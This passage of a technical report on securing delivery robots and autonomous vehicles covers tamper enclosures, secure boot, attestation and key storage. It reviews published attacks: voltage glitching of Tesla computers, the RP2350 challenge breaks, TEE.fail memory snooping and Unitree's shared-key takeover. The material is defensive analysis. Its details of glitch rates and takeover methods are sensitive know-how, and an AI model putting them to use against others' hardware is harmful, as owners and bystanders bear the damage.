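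The device therefore needs strong error correction, which creates a new problem. The drill hole in the envelope removed about 80 of an estimated maximum of 560 bits of randomness. If the correction can repair that much damage, the device will obtain the right key despite the hole. Garb and colleagues use a wiretap code, which is meant to correct the device's own errors while leaving an intruder short of information. For an attacker who sees a worse version of what the device sees, the greatest number of secret bits available per measurement is

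*C* = max [*I*(*A*;*B*) − *I*(*A*;*E*)].

*A* is the original value, *B* is what the intact device measures later, and *E* is what the attacker can still read. *I* is the number of bits of information that *B* or *E* gives about *A*, and the designer encodes *A* to make the difference between the two as large as possible. In an ideal case without noise, where each measurement yields 3 bits and drilling destroys a tenth of them, *C* is 0.3 bits per measurement, so a 128-bit secret would need 427 measurements.

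In a simulation, Garb and colleagues reached 100-bit security from a 306-bit secret. However, in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated that a practical enclosure with 3 bits per measurement needs at least 459 measurements for 128-bit security, more than three times as many as the envelope provides. They also proved that earlier helper-data schemes could not reach the required security without leaking information about the secret. Adding measurements is not enough, because the same hole destroys a smaller share of a larger mesh. The electrodes must also be laid out so that even a small hole spoils many values.

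The key must also be reliable. Maringer and Hiller give a target of fewer than one failed key in a million attempts, or even in a billion. If 2,000 robots each start twice a day, they make 1.46 million attempts a year, so there would be one or two failures a year at the lower standard and one in about 700 years at the higher. A failure caused by passing noise is not serious, because the robot can measure again.

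### Listening for an intruder with radio waves

A mesh is awkward to wrap around a whole robot because the robot has vents, cables and a lid that staff must open. Anti-tamper radio needs only a metal case and a few antennas. One antenna transmits, the waves bounce around inside the case, and another antenna measures the signal strength at each frequency. Any metal object that enters the case changes these measurements.

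Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, recorded 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compared each with a reference from the intact case. If *a* is the present strength and *b* the reference, the deviation at that frequency is

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

*d* is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. A drop from 1 to 0.8 gives 0.02, and a drop to 0.5 gives 0.2. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

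In the main test, a machine repeatedly pushed a needle 1 millimetre thick through holes in the lid of a working server, to a depth of 40 millimetres, for ten days. During this time the processors alternated between idling and full load, which changed their temperature by more than 20 degrees. Before the test, the team took 300 readings without a needle and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions without a false alarm. With radio chips costing less than five dollars each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

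These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. The team set the threshold just high enough to exclude every false alarm in the data, so the absence of false alarms is not an independent result. The 117 positions were also in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. A needle could enter at 170 positions, so detecting it at all 117 would still cover only 69 percent of them. The system is also insensitive close to the walls. In an empty box, the needle had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 millimetres deep. The system averaged ten readings, which take 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 7 seconds with the cheap chips.

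A follow-up experiment examined moving parts, which matter more in a robot than in a server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres at 250 positions in a desktop computer with a fan. They added a panel of 64 small electronic reflectors that can change how radio waves travel inside the case. For the fan test, they used a band 20 megahertz wide, which is easier to reconcile with radio regulations than the original 7 gigahertz.

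| Condition | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random reflector settings | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, threshold from fan-off test | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors removed most of the fan's effect, but a false alarm rate of 2.4 percent is still far too high for a system that erases keys. At one reading per second, it would mean a false alarm about every 42 seconds. Resetting the threshold is the better choice, although the system then misses almost a quarter of the needles.

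The reflectors also help against an attacker who builds a copy of the case, works out how a needle would change the signal and transmits a signal that cancels the change. If the robot switches at random between secret reflector settings, the attacker does not know what to cancel. With a bandwidth of 320 megahertz, fewer than 10 percent of needles went undetected under this attack. Both experiments used stationary computers indoors. A robot that bumps over kerbs with a shifting load is harder to protect, and Staat and colleagues list vibration, shock, humidity and wider temperature swings as conditions a real system would have to allow for.

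### Erasing the keys when the power is off

The usual tamper response is zeroization, the erasure of secret keys so that the data they protect can no longer be read. It is quick because the device needs to delete only a few hundred bits, even if the encrypted maps and video fill a disk. An attacker can prevent zeroization by switching the machine off first, because the sensors and the erasure circuit both need power.

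Battery-backed designs keep the keys in memory that loses its contents without power, and a small battery supplies both this memory and the sensors. A 1,000 milliampere-hour battery can run a mesh monitor that draws 20 microamperes for 5.7 years, but it can run a radio monitor that averages 20 milliamperes for only 50 hours. When the battery runs out, the keys are lost, which is safe but means the owner's machine needs new ones. If the designers store the keys permanently to avoid this, a thief can wait for the battery to die. Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power to their radio system as a sign of tampering, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off.

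A delivery robot's main battery could power a mesh monitor for years, but a thief can disconnect it in seconds. A backup battery therefore belongs inside the protected enclosure, where nobody can reach it without triggering the sensors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping devices powered even during shipment, much as hauliers keep refrigerated goods cold.

A PUF enclosure avoids the problem because there is no key in the device to steal while it is off. The two designs fail differently:

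| | Battery-backed erasure | PUF enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine off | Sensors stay on and trigger erasure at once | No sensing, but no usable key either |
| Machine on | The same sensors continue | Needs additional fast sensors |
| Main point of failure | The battery | Changes too large for the error correction |
| After a false trigger | Keys are gone for good | Key may return when conditions return to normal |

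The PUF enclosure needs fast sensors because rebuilding its key can take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key is also in the chip's working memory while the machine runs, so an attacker who reaches the live circuits may be able to read it. For a sensing station that spends months in storage, the PUF enclosure is the better choice once its security is well established. Battery-backed erasure suits a robot that returns to a charger every night, because staff can check the backup battery regularly and replace it before it fails.

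### Heat, vibration and rough handling

A false alarm that erases a robot's keys can put it out of service, which may be all an attacker wants. Environmental conditions can cause such an alarm even when every part works correctly. Garb and colleagues cite a commercial security module for data centres that registers tampering below −20 or above 100 degrees. The lower limit is no problem in a heated building, but it would rule out the module for a survey drone in an Arctic winter.

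Sensors also change with age. *NonSense* (2026) tested tamper sensors in FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Accelerated ageing made sensors that measure signal delays drift substantially, and some voltage sensors stopped giving valid readings. The paper also draws on earlier attacks in which low voltage or cooling disabled the clock, the sensor or the response. It recommends monitoring the sensors' own health, recalibrating them under controlled conditions, and building alarm and erasure circuits that work without the clock they guard. However, a system that keeps recalibrating to follow slow changes may also adapt to a slow attack.

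The way designers combine sensors greatly affects how often false alarms erase a robot's keys. Suppose a robot has ten sensors and each gives one false alarm in ten years. If any single sensor can erase the keys, the robot loses them once a year on average, and a fleet of 2,000 has 2,000 erasures a year. If two sensors must respond within the same minute, independent false alarms would cause about one erasure across the fleet every 300 years. The real benefit is smaller, since a hard kick or hot weather can set off several sensors at once. Requiring two sensors also helps an attacker who disables all but one, because the remaining sensor can't erase the keys by itself.

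Street robots are often kicked, so a shock alone should not trigger erasure. It can trigger an alarm and a recording, but erasure should require evidence of entry, such as a broken mesh. Authorised staff also need a service procedure for opening the enclosure without triggering erasure, because a technician who changes a cable disturbs the same sensors as a thief.

### Responses that damage the hardware

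Erasing the keys does not prevent someone from installing new software on the hardware. To stop reuse altogether, designers can add elements that permanently disable a chip. Petrie and Aarne discuss doing this with excess voltage, one-time switches inside the chip and reactive material on its surface. Such measures reduce what an attacker can gain, but *Provably safe systems* (2023) warns that they can also be used to deny service. A vandal who learns what triggers the response can destroy an expensive computer without opening the robot.

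The best-known claims of such sabotage in the field come from the war in Ukraine. Press accounts in 2025 described captured Ukrainian drones with software that could burn out the USB port, block reprogramming or let Ukraine take over a drone that Russian troops were reusing. The accounts relied on footage that circulated on Russian social media, which can show that a drone failed after capture but not whether its makers intended the failure or how often it happens. Russian users had reason to warn each other even on weak evidence, and Ukraine would benefit if the belief spread, because fear of sabotage discourages reuse whether or not the software exists.

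A military owner benefits if a captured drone stops working, but a delivery robot is more likely to end up with a passer-by, a scrap dealer or a repair shop, who may not know that it contains a destructive device. One-time switches that disable a chip electrically pose little danger to these people, but reactive material could burn them, and software that attacks connected equipment could ruin the laptop of someone looking for the owner's address. If the keys are gone and the parts no longer work without the owner's approval, physical destruction adds little protection for a commercial robot, and a return address printed on the outside would be more useful to its owner.

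## Protecting keys, AI models and start-up inside the chips

A thief who gets through the enclosure before the robot can erase its keys has plenty of time to work on the circuit board. The chips themselves must then reject altered programs and stop anyone from copying the keys or the AI model.

### Secure boot from read-only memory to the model file

Secure boot means starting a device so that each stage runs only after its digital signature has been verified. In a delivery robot's main computer, the sequence could look like this:

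1. The processor begins with code in read-only memory (ROM), which is part of the chip's circuitry and cannot be changed. This code reads a hash of the maker's public key from fuses, which are bits that the factory can write only once. The ROM and the fuses together are the root of trust.
2. The ROM code loads the full public key from an ordinary memory chip, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. Storing the hash takes 256 fuses, while a typical RSA key would take 3,072.
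3. With this key, the ROM code verifies the bootloader, a small program that prepares the memory and loads the next stage.
4. The bootloader verifies the operating system, which in turn verifies the driving software.
5. The driving software verifies the AI model file before using it.

The last step matters because someone who replaces the model can change how the robot drives without changing any code. It is also the slowest step. Hashing a 4-gigabyte model at 1 gigabyte per second adds about four seconds to every start. A hash tree avoids this wait. The maker divides the file into about a million 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and signs that final hash. The robot can then check any block when it reads it, using 20 further hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

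Secure boot checks that firmware is genuine but does not hide it. Medam and Bruce (2026) point out in *Automotive HSMs* that cars typically use secure boot without encrypting the firmware. A thief can therefore often read the programs even if the chip would refuse to run a changed version.

The chip should copy a file into its internal memory and then verify that copy. If it verifies the file in external memory and then loads it from there, an attacker may be able to swap the file in between.

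### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot stops altered software on the robot, but it does not tell the owner what is running. Measured boot keeps a record for this purpose. Before each program runs, the previous one computes its hash *h* and adds it to a register *M* that software can extend but not overwrite:

*M*(new) = SHA-256(*M*(old) ‖ *h*)

The sign ‖ means the two numbers are joined end to end. If any program changes, or the programs run in a different order, the final value of *M* changes.

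The robot can then prove what software it is running by sending the backend a signed report, a process called attestation. The backend first sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with *M*, using a private key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't replay an old report. The backend then compares *M* with a list of approved values. If *M* isn't on the list, the backend can withhold orders, maps and keys.

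A sensing station without a connection can use the register locally. Its security hardware releases the storage key only if *M* has the expected value, so altered software can start but cannot access the data.

An attestation covers only what the designers chose to measure. EVE-OS, an operating system for computers installed outside data centres, measured its early start-up programs but not its whole file system. According to Vulners' *PT-2026-6369*, an attacker could take out the disk, change files and put it back without the measurements revealing the change. Attestation also describes the machine only as it was at start-up, so if someone later breaks into a running robot through a flaw in approved software, the register still holds the start-up value.

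### Where to keep a key

Private and symmetric keys must be kept secret, unlike the public-key hash held in fuses. Designers have four main places to store these keys.

| Place | How it protects the key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Permanent bits inside the processor | The key is physically there even with the power off |
| Secure element | A separate chip, built to resist probing, that uses the key on request | Its connection to the processor runs across the circuit board |
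| Hardware security module (HSM) | An isolated part of the main chip with its own key memory | It shares a power supply with the main chip and holds few keys |
| Chip-level PUF | The chip regenerates the key at each start from its own irregularities | The key exists in the chip while it is running |

A chip-level PUF works like the PUF enclosure, with helper data and error correction, but typically uses the pattern that memory cells settle into when the power comes on. Unlike the enclosure, it does not detect a hole in the case.

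Medam and Bruce consider HSMs the best fit for cars because trusted platform modules, the security chips common in office computers, respond too slowly for much real-time work and cost more to integrate. The strongest HSMs have their own processor and memory, while the cheapest are mostly firmware on a shared processor, where a configuration error can undo their separation from other software. Vehicles also stay in service for 10 to 20 years, and nobody can replace an HSM's ROM or root keys during that time.

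An HSM or secure element is most useful because it lets software use a key without being able to read it. The key stays in a slot inside the chip, and programs send the chip data to sign or decrypt. A thief who takes over the main processor can still make these requests while holding the robot, but cannot extract the key to use elsewhere, and the owner can block the robot.

### Encrypted storage, memory and weights

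Unlike a laptop that asks for a password before decrypting its disk, an unattended machine has to restart after a power failure with nobody there to type one, so it must hold everything it needs to unlock itself. Encrypting its storage protects the data if a thief removes the memory chip, but a thief who takes the whole robot can switch it on. The data then remain safe only if the thief can't bypass secure boot and the running software blocks access to them.

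Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does, have a further difficulty. At each step the processor computes sums such as

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where the *x* values come from the sensors or the previous step and the *w* values are the weights. It needs the actual weights to do this. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow to steer a robot. The weights therefore have to be in readable form somewhere, and the designer can choose only where.

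A model's weights are safest inside the processor, but they rarely fit there. A model with 2 billion weights of one byte each takes up 2 gigabytes, far more than the memory inside a typical chip. If the robot runs the model ten times a second, the processor reads 20 gigabytes per second over the memory bus, the wires between it and its memory chips. Anyone who can connect a probe to the bus can record the weights unless the processor encrypts everything it sends out and decrypts it on return.

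Servers already do this with trusted execution environments, which are meant to protect a program even from whoever controls the rest of the computer. In 2025, three attacks defeated this protection through physical access to the memory bus. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it extracted keys from protected environments on both Intel and AMD processors. The TEE.fail device sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built theirs for under $1,000, according to CyberInsider.

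TEE.fail recovers keys from patterns in encrypted memory, without breaking the encryption itself. To save time and space, the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can't read a value but can see when it recurs, and enough repetitions during a signing operation reveal the key. Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys, which let an attacker forge a report that software is running under protection when it is not. That also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI workloads, which relies on such reports. Model weights can also leak through patterns in encrypted data. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted them this way.

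Adding a counter to every encryption would hide the repetitions, and adding a check value would reveal altered data. At 8 bytes each per 64-byte block, the two would increase storage by 25%, or 4 gigabytes for 16 gigabytes of data. They would also slow down every access. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attack works only if the attacker has also taken over the core of the operating system. The attacks were on server processors, and the same device would usually not fit a robot without rework because a robot's memory chips are usually soldered to the board. But servers in a data centre are guarded, while someone who steals a robot already has physical access to it. Memory encryption of this kind would therefore only delay the thief, and it should not be the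 sole protection for a valuable key.

### Fault injection and side channels in principle

Fault injection can exploit a chip's need for a certain voltage to work at its normal speed. If the voltage drops for a moment, some signals arrive too late and the processor may skip an instruction. If it skips the start-up instruction that stops the chip when a signature is invalid, the chip runs the program anyway. Electromagnetic pulses and laser light can cause similar errors in a smaller area of the chip.

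Most attempts fail, so an attacker automates them and restarts the chip after each one. Designers respond by checking twice, inserting random delays and adding glitch detectors, which are circuits that halt the chip when they sense a disturbance.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker takes measurements from the chip without disturbing it. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it is processing, so an attacker can record the consumption during many encryptions and test guesses about the key against the recordings. With AES, the standard symmetric cipher, the attacker can test the key one byte at a time. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so there are 4,096 guesses to test instead of 2¹²⁸.

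Noise makes this difficult, but averaging N recordings reduces it by a factor of √N. If the noise is 100 times stronger than the signal and the attacker wants the signal to be four times stronger than the remaining noise, they need (4 × 100)² = 160,000 recordings, which takes less than three minutes at 1,000 per second.

Secret sharing makes this attack much harder. The chip splits each sensitive value into random parts that give the original only when combined, and processes the parts separately, so the power consumption at any one moment depends on a random number. With two parts, the attacker has to combine two noisy measurements, and the number of recordings needed grows roughly with the fourth power of the noise-to-signal ratio. The attack in the same example would then need about 1.6 billion recordings, which would take 18 days.

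### The Tegra and Tesla cases

The best-documented attacks on the computers of autonomous vehicles come from researchers at the Technical University of Berlin. In 2021, a team there used voltage faults to bypass the entire boot security of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor that Tesla had used in its Autopilot driving computer and Mercedes-Benz in its entertainment system. Nvidia had built in a bootloader for factory tests and disabled it with fuses in the chips it shipped. The faults re-enabled this bootloader, which let the team run its own code with the highest privileges and extract the decryption keys for later start-up stages.

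A small added circuit could repeat the fault at every start, so a vehicle could return to its owner from a workshop looking normal and run someone else's software from then on.

By 2023, Tesla had replaced the Nvidia processor with chips of its own design, and TU Berlin researchers broke into those by voltage glitching as well. German press reports said the equipment cost about 600 euros. In a talk for the Chaos Computer Club, the researchers said they could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also obtained a key, unique to each computer, that Autopilot uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Anyone with this key can impersonate that one car. The researchers also saw a benefit to the attack, because the protections that keep competitors from the code also keep independent crash investigators from the camera recordings.

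*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that Tesla's next computer, Hardware 4, had faster processors but "no new mitigations" against the attack. The computer's ROM compares the hash of the root certificate with a stored value, as in the sequence above. The researchers disturbed this stage to make the chip accept their own certificate, and it then treated every program they had signed as genuine.

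On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about 1 in 206. At 33 attempts per second, that is one success every six seconds. We can use these figures to estimate what further defences would achieve:

| Defence | Average time to success |
|---|---|
| None | 6 seconds |
| A second check that needs its own fault | 21 minutes |
| A third check | 3 days |
| One check, with a minute's wait after each failure | 3.4 hours |

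The calculation assumes that each fault succeeds independently with the same probability. This may overstate the protection, because an attacker who has worked out the timing of one fault may find the next one easier. A thief who has the computer at home could also wait out any of these delays. A permanent lock after ten failures would reduce the chance of success to 5 percent per computer, but failed starts caused by a loose connector or failing battery would also count towards the lock.

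Hardware 4 protects its AI model in several layers. Tesla's servers send the weights in encrypted form, together with a key encrypted for that one computer. A coprocessor decrypts the key, and the readable weights stay in a protected part of the AI processor's memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues report that an attacker can still extract the weight key, because it passes through the coprocessor's ordinary memory. Anyone with this key can decrypt the weights as they arrive, without access to the protected memory.

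The chip's root key and another built-in key seem to be safe. The hardware loads them directly into key slots, so they never appear in memory that a program can read. The slots limited the damage even on a chip whose secure boot had failed, and the researchers recommend using them whenever possible.

### The RP2350 challenges

Unlike Tesla, the computer maker Raspberry Pi invited attacks on its own chip. It offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret 128-bit value from the fuse memory of the RP2350, a small processor released in August 2024. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes the target as a locked-down chip, with secure boot on and the debug ports disabled. The chip's defences against faults included glitch detectors and a coprocessor that checks for skipped instructions.

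When nobody won in the first month, Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

| Attack | What it achieved | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
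| Power fault in the fuse memory | The chip misread its own settings and reopened the debug port | Changed circuits |
| Voltage fault in the USB start-up code | The chip ran code without checking its signature | New ROM code |
| Laser fault during the signature check | The chip checked one program and ran another | New ROM code |
| Two electromagnetic faults | A page of fuse memory stayed readable | New ROM code |
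| Imaging with an ion beam | The stored bits became visible | A different way of storing keys |

Some of the defences failed because their designers had tested them under the wrong conditions. Muench and colleagues found that the glitch detectors suited the chip's normal clock, but the USB start-up code ran on a slower one. The detectors also sense only their immediate surroundings, so a local electromagnetic pulse could go undetected. Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated its detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in a row and the cost of a laser attack.

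Revised chips block the first four attacks. The ROM in Raspberry Pi's A4 version blocks three of them, and Elektor reports that changes to the circuitry around the fuse memory block the other. Chips already in products keep their old ROM, so an owner needs to know which version each robot contains.

The ion beam attack has no such fix. IOActive's method shows whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is set, but not which. Raspberry Pi therefore suggests storing each bit of a key as a pair, 01 or 10, since both look the same to the attacker. A 128-bit key then needs 256 fuses. In case a refined attack could tell the pairs apart, the company advises storing a larger block of them and deriving the key from its hash. An attacker would then have to read the whole block correctly.

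The laser attack reached the circuits through the back of the chip, where no metal layers block the beam. Other manufacturers have begun to protect this side. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building such protection into the silicon.

At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi started a second challenge, on side channels. The target is the AES code that the revised chip uses to decrypt its firmware, which combines secret sharing with a random order of operations. After almost six months nobody had won, so the company switched off the randomisation to see whether secret sharing alone was enough protection. It kept the prize at $20,000 and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). In its own tests, the company could tell a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but found nothing that would substantially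 narrow the search for a real key.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The first challenge also went a month without a winner, and one reader commented that the bounty was too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

### Open and secret chip designs

Many chip makers keep their designs confidential, but Raspberry Pi publishes its chip's weaknesses because it thinks secrecy mainly harms customers, who go on relying on protections that attackers already know how to defeat. Secrecy slows the first attacker but not those who follow. Nvidia's hidden bootloader, for example, stayed secret only until one team examined a chip and published what it found.

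Caliptra is an attempt to build a root of trust in the open. *Verifying a Caliptra Boot-FSM Bug with mununu* (Cerrutti, 2026) lists Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia as contributors and describes Caliptra as a block that companies can reuse inside data-centre chips. Because the design is public, Cerrutti, an outsider, could analyse one of its bugs with formal methods, which check a circuit's behaviour mathematically.

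In December 2026, the AI company Anthropic described how its model Claude finds logic bugs, which ordinary testing tools often miss because the program breaks its own rules without crashing. One of the newly found bugs was in Caliptra. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, identifies it as CVE-2026-11835, a flaw that Caliptra's developers had published in August, and says they have fixed it.

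The flaw let an attacker change the firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before it was loaded, because Caliptra accepted a memory address during an update without confirming that it lay in the permitted area. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), attestation still gave the hash of the original firmware. The machine would therefore have appeared healthy to the owner's backend. The attacker first had to take over another controller on the same chip, which partly explains the moderate severity of 5.6 out of 10. Because the error was in ROM code, a corrected design normally helps only chips made afterwards.

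Publishing source code does not guarantee that anyone will check it for flaws. EDK II, the open-source basis of most server start-up firmware, had a flaw in its network start-up code that dated from April 2008. AI models at Google and Anthropic found it independently in 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot switched on. The code fix was available by early December, but most servers had not yet received new firmware.

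Attackers can use AI to read public code too, so the advantage of openness now depends more on how quickly fixes reach machines. That is a problem for robots, which may run for years on the same chips. An open design is still the better choice for a new fleet, provided someone pays for a thorough review before the ROM becomes permanent. With a secret design, the owner should at least ask for the results of independent fault-injection tests on the exact chip version.

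### Making one broken unit useless against the next

None of these protections makes a chip unbreakable. Raspberry Pi admitted when it launched its first challenge that everything is hackable given enough time and resources. The designers of Caliptra left recovery out of its core partly because, as the CHIPS Alliance specification puts it, "a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities". Owners can aim instead to make attacks unprofitable. If an attacker spends *F* on developing a method and *u* on each robot, and gains *v* from each of *n* robots, the profit is

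*n*(*v* − *u*) − *F*.

Suppose the method costs 50,000 euros to develop, stealing and opening each robot costs another 1,000, and each robot's keys and recordings are worth 300. The attacker loses money on every robot. Even if someone publishes the method and the development cost *F* falls to almost nothing, each robot still costs more to attack than its contents are worth. But if 2,000 robots share a key, an attacker can spend 51,000 euros to break into one robot and gain 600,000.

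Better chips raise *u*, and separate keys keep *v* small. As with the Shark vacuums, separate keys help only if every permission is also tied to one device. A second Caliptra flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) rates at only 1.8 out of 10, shows that designers can easily miss this requirement. Caliptra lets a manufacturer reopen a chip's debug port with a signed token, but it did not check that the token was for that chip, so an attacker with access to the signing service could use a token issued for one chip to unlock another.

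Giving each robot separate keys does not limit the loss if the AI model is stolen, because every robot carries the same model. If the model cost 5 million euros to train, a competitor could spend far more than 51,000 on opening one robot and still save money. An owner can reduce the loss by giving robots only the model they need for driving and keeping the training data and larger models on guarded servers. Replacing the model regularly also helps because a stolen copy becomes outdated, but a thief who can still extract the weight key from a working robot will get the replacement too.

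## Closing the ways in from outside

An attacker does not need to open a robot or disturb its chips if the robot accepts commands from anyone over a radio link. To prevent this, the owner first lists every interface (any point where data can enter the machine) and removes any that are not needed. On the remaining interfaces, the robot has to check who sent each message (authentication) and whether that sender may request the action (authorisation). Isolation limits the damage if one of these checks fails.

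Removal comes first because it is the most reliable step, as in Aurora's trucks, which have no remote steering for an intruder to misuse.

### Listing the interfaces and removing what nobody needs

For a delivery robot, the list could look like this:

| Interface | Who needs it in service | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Debug port | Nobody | Disable it permanently in the factory |
| USB and network sockets | Technicians | Put them under the locked lid and require a login |
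| Bluetooth setup | Whoever installs the robot | Keep it off until someone presses a button inside the body |
| Wi-Fi | Depot staff, for large downloads | Join only the depot's network |
| Mobile network | Backend and remote operators | Allow only connections that the robot opens to the backend |
| Internal bus, which links the robot's own parts | The parts | Authenticate the messages between them |
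| Cloud account | Owner and staff | Limit each account to its own robots |
| Microphones and cameras | Driving software, customers | Treat perceived words as information, not as orders |

An interface that people need only occasionally can stay off the rest of the time. If staff use Bluetooth setup once a year and it switches itself off after ten minutes, a stranger has only ten minutes a year to attack it.

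The list should come from examining a finished robot, because suppliers may have added connections that the owner doesn't know about. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and found exposed debug connectors on the circuit board. They also found that the robot connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting and sent them a report every 300 seconds. The captured reports contained battery, joint and software data. The researchers suspected that the robot could also send out sound and video, but their ten-minute recording did not confirm it.

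External sockets are just as easy to overlook. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists three network sockets and a USB port on the four-legged robot. None required authentication, and the robot's router gave a network address to any device plugged in. An intruder could then monitor all the robot's data, because its software, the widely used ROS 2, does not authenticate messages by default.

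Closing one route to a dangerous function may leave another open. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a function in Unitree's Go2 robot dog that runs programs written by users. At first, anyone on the robot's internal network could call it. A later firmware version hid that channel, but Laflamme and a colleague reached the same function through the phone app on the day they tried. Unitree then issued patches in version 1.1.13. The network flaw will probably remain in the EDU version because of that product's requirements, so an owner who puts this development model on the street may have a robot whose interface is open by design.

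### What an authenticated command contains

Suppose a remote operator wants to open the lid of robot 17. The backend sends a message that names the robot, the action and the operator, adds a serial number and an expiry time, and signs all of it. The robot then goes through four steps:

1. Identity: the signature must match the public key of a sender the robot knows.
2. Permission: that sender must have the right to open this robot's lid at this place and time.
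3. Freshness: the command must be new and not a recording of an old one.
4. Log: the robot records the command, the sender and its own decision, and sends a copy to the backend.

Permission usually depends on the sender's role. For example, a customer may open one compartment at the delivery address, but only a technician may change settings. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe a similar protocol for military drones, which requires different levels of authority for actions such as pointing the camera and changing the route. They used mathematical checking tools to verify that the drone ignores orders a ground station lacks the authority to give.

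The simplest way to check freshness is a counter. If the last command was number 4,816, the robot accepts 4,817 or anything higher. Once it has accepted 4,817, it rejects a recording of that command. The robot has to keep the counter in memory that survives a power cut, or an attacker could restart it and replay old commands. A counter doesn't help if the attacker records a command while jamming the robot's receiver, because the robot has never received that number and would still accept it an hour later. If commands expire after ten seconds, the robot will reject the late copy, provided its clock is right.

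The robot can instead send the backend a fresh random number, or nonce, as in attestation, and accept only a signed command that contains it. This needs neither a clock nor a stored counter, but it takes an extra exchange of messages, and the nonce has to be long. A 16-bit nonce has 65,536 possible values, so an attacker who has recorded one command and can request ten nonces per second would see the matching value after about 1.8 hours on average. With a 128-bit nonce, the average wait would be far longer than the age of the universe.

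The log should include rejected commands. Genuine operators rarely send commands that the robot rejects, so twenty rejections in a minute suggest that someone is probing it. The owner may then find out before an attempt succeeds.

### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption hides a command from eavesdroppers but does not do any of these checks by itself. An attacker can replay an encrypted message without understanding it, and can also change it if it was encrypted with some common methods.

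Suppose a message sets a robot's speed limit to 5 kilometres per hour, or 0101 in binary. The sender compares each bit with a secret key bit and writes 1 where they differ. With the key 0011, the encrypted message is 0110. An attacker who doesn't know the key can still flip the first bit, which gives 1110. The robot decrypts this to 1101, a speed limit of 13. Authenticated encryption protects against such changes by adding a check value that only someone with the key can calculate.

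Encryption also does not verify who is at the other end of a connection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's media-streaming software did not check certificates, so it could have set up an encrypted connection with an impostor.

### Unitree, Shark and Ghost Robotics

Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's robots, in September 2025. The robots encrypted setup messages, but they all used the same key, which Makris had published in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). They accepted anyone who could encrypt with this key as an authorised user. They then failed to check the Wi-Fi settings they received, so an attacker could hide commands in those settings and gain full control. The flaw affected two robot dogs and two humanoids because all four models share firmware, according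 to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*.

An infected robot could attack others over Bluetooth without further help from the attacker. If every infected robot infected one more every ten minutes, an infection that began with one robot would spread through a depot of 2,000 robots within range of one another in 11 doublings, or less than two hours.

Despite the shared key, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. They also listed "no hardcoded secrets" among its strengths, which contradicts their own findings.

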